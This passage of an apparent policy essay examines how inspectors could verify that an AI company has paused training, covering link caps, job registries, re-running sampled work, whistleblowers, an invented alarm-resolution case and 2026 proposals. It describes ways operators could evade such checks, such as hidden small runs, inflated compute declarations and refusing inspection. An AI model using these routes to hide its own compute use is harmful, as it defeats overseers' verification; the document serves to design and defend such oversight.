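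Even text might exceed the cap. Cankaya and colleagues assumed 2,000 tokens per GPU per second for a busy modern service. A group of 128 GPUs would then produce 256,000 tokens a second, or 544 KB/s at 17 bits each, over four times the cap. With the 200 bytes of packaging per token they also assumed, the traffic would be 51 MB/s, more than low-communication training needs. The cap could work only if the operator packed its tokens tightly and inspectors reset the limit for each service.

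A cap also does nothing to stop training inside a group. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, one group could complete

128 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²² operations

in two weeks. Link caps can therefore help show that no run exceeds a permitted size, but not that a site only serves.

### Registries of chip use

A registry of chip use can include a transcript of a training run, which contains everything needed to repeat the run: the data, settings, saved checkpoints and random seed (the starting number for the software's random choices). An operator could start keeping transcripts almost immediately, but without further checks a transcript is only a detailed declaration by the operator.

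Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a registry for companies that promise to slow down rather than stop. A company would log every job's GPU-hours, owner, chip type and time. It would also log which model is used in jobs that run one, and the code and data for research jobs. Software and staff would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and other research. Every two weeks, the company would publish the share of its computing that went to each category and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not make models more capable. An outside auditor would check the figures.

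This procedure suits pauses like OpenAI's in August better than a power meter does, because OpenAI defined that pause partly by purpose. But someone has to judge each job's purpose, and Dean and Larsen concede many edge cases. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor.

At the 100 MW site, 78,000 chips provide 26.2 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If hidden training used 6% of that, it would total 1.6 million GPU-hours, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

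### Re-running a sample of declared work

Inspectors can check a registry by picking entries at random, re-running the work and comparing the results. If 3% of a site's entries are false, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If each entry covers an hour on one eight-chip server, a single similar server could re-run the whole sample in about four days. Finding a server that both sides trust is difficult, because the operator must be confident that it will not leak the model and the inspectors must be confident that its results are genuine. Scher and Thiergart envisage a jointly secured data centre that reports only whether the work matches, and they expect it to take one to five years to develop.

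A match is weaker evidence for serving than for training. Inspectors can in principle closely repeat a training run with a fixed seed and data order, but a server's answers can vary slightly with the other requests it was processing at the time. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation. The registry Dean and Larsen envisage also leaves out customers' text when the company has promised not to keep it. Inspectors cannot re-run those requests, so if a company serves many such customers, they could be unable to check a large share of its work this way.

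Correct results also don't show how much computing the work took. To save memory, training software often calculates the same intermediate results twice. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ operations but on which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could declare the larger figure for a run that needed only the smaller one, and inspectors would have to know how the software worked to notice.

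### What staff can reveal

Employees can confirm or contradict all four kinds of claim, including claims about purpose. To encourage them to report violations, Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would cancel any contract that forbids staff to report violations and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

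If 20 people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64%. If three people know, it falls to 14%. AI agents now do a growing share of developers' work, so fewer people may need to know about a run. A report may also arrive only after a short pause has ended.

Scher also proposes placing full-time auditors inside companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors would hear about problems sooner than visiting inspectors, and could ask engineers about an unusual job while it was still running. A cheaper option is to have five or more employees from different departments sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent violator, but it would put more people at legal risk for a false statement.

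### Which work the proposals would catch

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification methods, three technical and three that rely on people, that could support many different rules. Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others, so a flaw in one would not necessarily make verification fail.

The draft agreement would let companies keep serving existing models but ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³. Runs between 10²² and these limits would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check the code against a list of permitted methods. Smaller runs would need no approval. A company that had promised to train nothing could therefore break its promise with a run of 10²¹ operations, and the draft would not require it to report the run.

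Inspecting clusters does even less to stop research. Scher cites a study that found about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, an eight-chip server completes that many in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could find all such servers, and relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to uncover secret projects. A developer that has really stopped its large runs can therefore still research ways to improve the next one.

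### An anomaly as the start of an inquiry

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with false alarms for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a plant's records of its nuclear material with measurements by IAEA inspectors. The two rarely match exactly, because instruments have errors and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. Seals also break by accident, and cameras fail.

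When the agency's inspectors find an anomaly, they ask the operator to explain it, compare the explanation with other records and measure again if they need to. If that doesn't settle the matter, the agency can ask for a special inspection. Its board can eventually declare that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, without having to prove that anyone made a weapon.

North Korea is the best-known case. In 1992, samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more times than it had declared. The IAEA asked for explanations and then, in February 1993, for access to two further sites. North Korea refused, and in April the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council. As Baker and colleagues note, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. An AI agreement could also make refusal a breach of the rules, because otherwise an operator with something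 to hide could always do better by refusing than by answering.

### One inspection from declaration to resolved alarm

This invented case shows how the methods might work together. A company has 10,240 H100s in 80 groups of 128 and promises that for two weeks the site will only serve customers. The parts of an inspection to check that promise exist today only as ordinary equipment, laboratory prototypes or proposals.

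Ten days before the pause, the company declares its chips, the three models it will serve, the software versions and the places where it stores checkpoints. Inspectors count the chips, install seals and cameras, and cap the links between groups. They fit identical sealed boxes to all the servers, and some of the boxes contain current probes. They check the code and make reference recordings while the company serves each model under light and heavy load, and they also record idle chips. They then run a short training job, with the company's agreement, to check that it sets off the alarm.

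At the start of the pause, the company cancels its training jobs. The inspectors compute a hash of every checkpoint so they can tell later whether anyone has changed it.

At 02:10 on the fifth night, probes in group 37 raise an alarm that continues for hours. The inspectors first check their own equipment. The seals are intact, and the cameras show nobody near the racks. The registry lists the group as serving a chat model, its outside traffic is below the cap, and no large new files have appeared in storage. This is consistent with serving, but a small training run inside one group could look the same, so the alarm stays open.

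The company says its engineers installed a new version of the serving software on group 37 at 02:00 as a trial, and the installation record supports this. To test the explanation, inspectors randomly choose 50 requests from the alarm period and re-run them with the new software on a trusted server that has its own probe. The answers closely match the originals, and the current shows the same unusual pattern as in group 37.

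A few of the chips could still have answered all the requests while the others did something else, so the inspectors compare the total number of tokens the group produced with the speed they measured on the trusted server. They find that producing those tokens accounts for nearly all of the group's time.

The inspectors close the alarm on the seventh day and record that the company should have declared the new software in advance. They add the new pattern to the reference recordings and repeat the training test to confirm that the alarm still works. Finally, they check whether the same pattern appeared elsewhere earlier in the pause.

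If the explanation had failed, the inspectors could have disconnected group 37 and interviewed the engineers. In the worst case, all 128 chips would have been training for seven days:

128 × 168 hours ≈ 21,500 chip-hours ≈ 3 × 10²² operations

The inspectors could then no longer confirm that the site had only served models. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same unresolved alarm would matter much less, because the computation behind it could make up only 3% of a forbidden training run.

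### Policy at the end of 2026

Most 2026 policy proposals aim to slow AI development rather than stop it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

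*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the general pace. The essay still calls a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Of the five, the evaluators matter most for checking a claimed pause. Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will come from several organizations and monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing power among uses. An evaluator with an employee's access could check the list of running jobs and ask the engineers about them, which would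 test a claimed pause faster than most technical methods. But the company would admit evaluators voluntarily, and they might see only the clusters it chose to show them.

A statement from Anthropic in December complicates any limit on the size of training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement as saying that many used "considerably less", and says an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

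The next table shows what runs of different sizes would require at the 100 MW site, again at 400 trillion operations a second per chip.

| Size of run (operations) | GPU-hours | Time on all 78,000 chips | Share of the site's capacity over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 37 days | More than all of it |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 3.7 days | 26% |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 9 hours | 2.6% |
| 10²² | 6,900 | 5 minutes | 0.03% |

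The site is too small to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two weeks, but if a run of 10²⁵ can produce a leading model, inspectors have to account for at least three-quarters of the chips' time. A registry with Dean and Larsen's 6% error would be accurate enough for that, but not for the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A 6% error also amounts to more operations at a larger company, reaching 2.3 × 10²⁵ across ten such sites.

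backslashN considers Anthropic's figures very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because smaller unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous. That is a serious problem for any limit near 10²⁶. It is less of one for the draft agreement, which already sets its limit a hundred times lower. However, the draft also estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, so even the lower limit would have to keep falling unless the agreement also slowed research.

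Another option is to limit the model instead of the computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and cross each one only when they can monitor their models better. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks, and notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within such a limit while doing the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. Inspectors would also have to test the model itself, because power meters and link caps cannot do this.

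### Cost, secrecy and sovereignty

Operators can object that monitoring costs too much. The draft agreement acknowledges that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that the chips can stay in use because they are monitored. This argument is convincing for cameras and interviews, which cost little compared with the $19 million of hardware time that a two-week shutdown would waste at the 100 MW site. It is less convincing for link caps, which could disable services that customers pay for.

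Secrecy is a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that a registry could hold some of the most sensitive information a government has. They propose keeping the records encrypted and having a trusted computer report only whether those records are correct. The draft would also forbid inspectors from taking data or storage devices off the site.

Secrecy can keep important evidence from the public even when a company cooperates with an evaluator. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was still free to disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. If evaluators confirm a pause on similar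 terms, the public will have to trust their judgement.

Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites. The draft would allow less physical access at military and intelligence facilities and rely more on automated checks there, though it acknowledges that other countries might consider this unfair. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, so that neither would need the other to accept equipment it had made for itself. For designs that duplicate parts instead, they think raising the cost of security from 5% to 10% of a chip's price would be tolerable.

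The draft weakens its inspections to accommodate national sovereignty. Any member can request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. But all members of the governing council must approve the request, and the first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have no right to refuse such inspections, although according to Scher no member has ever demanded one.

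A company that pauses voluntarily can avoid most of this dispute by inviting auditors from its own country. That may satisfy its customers and government, but a foreign rival deciding whether to pause too would probably want to send its own inspectors.
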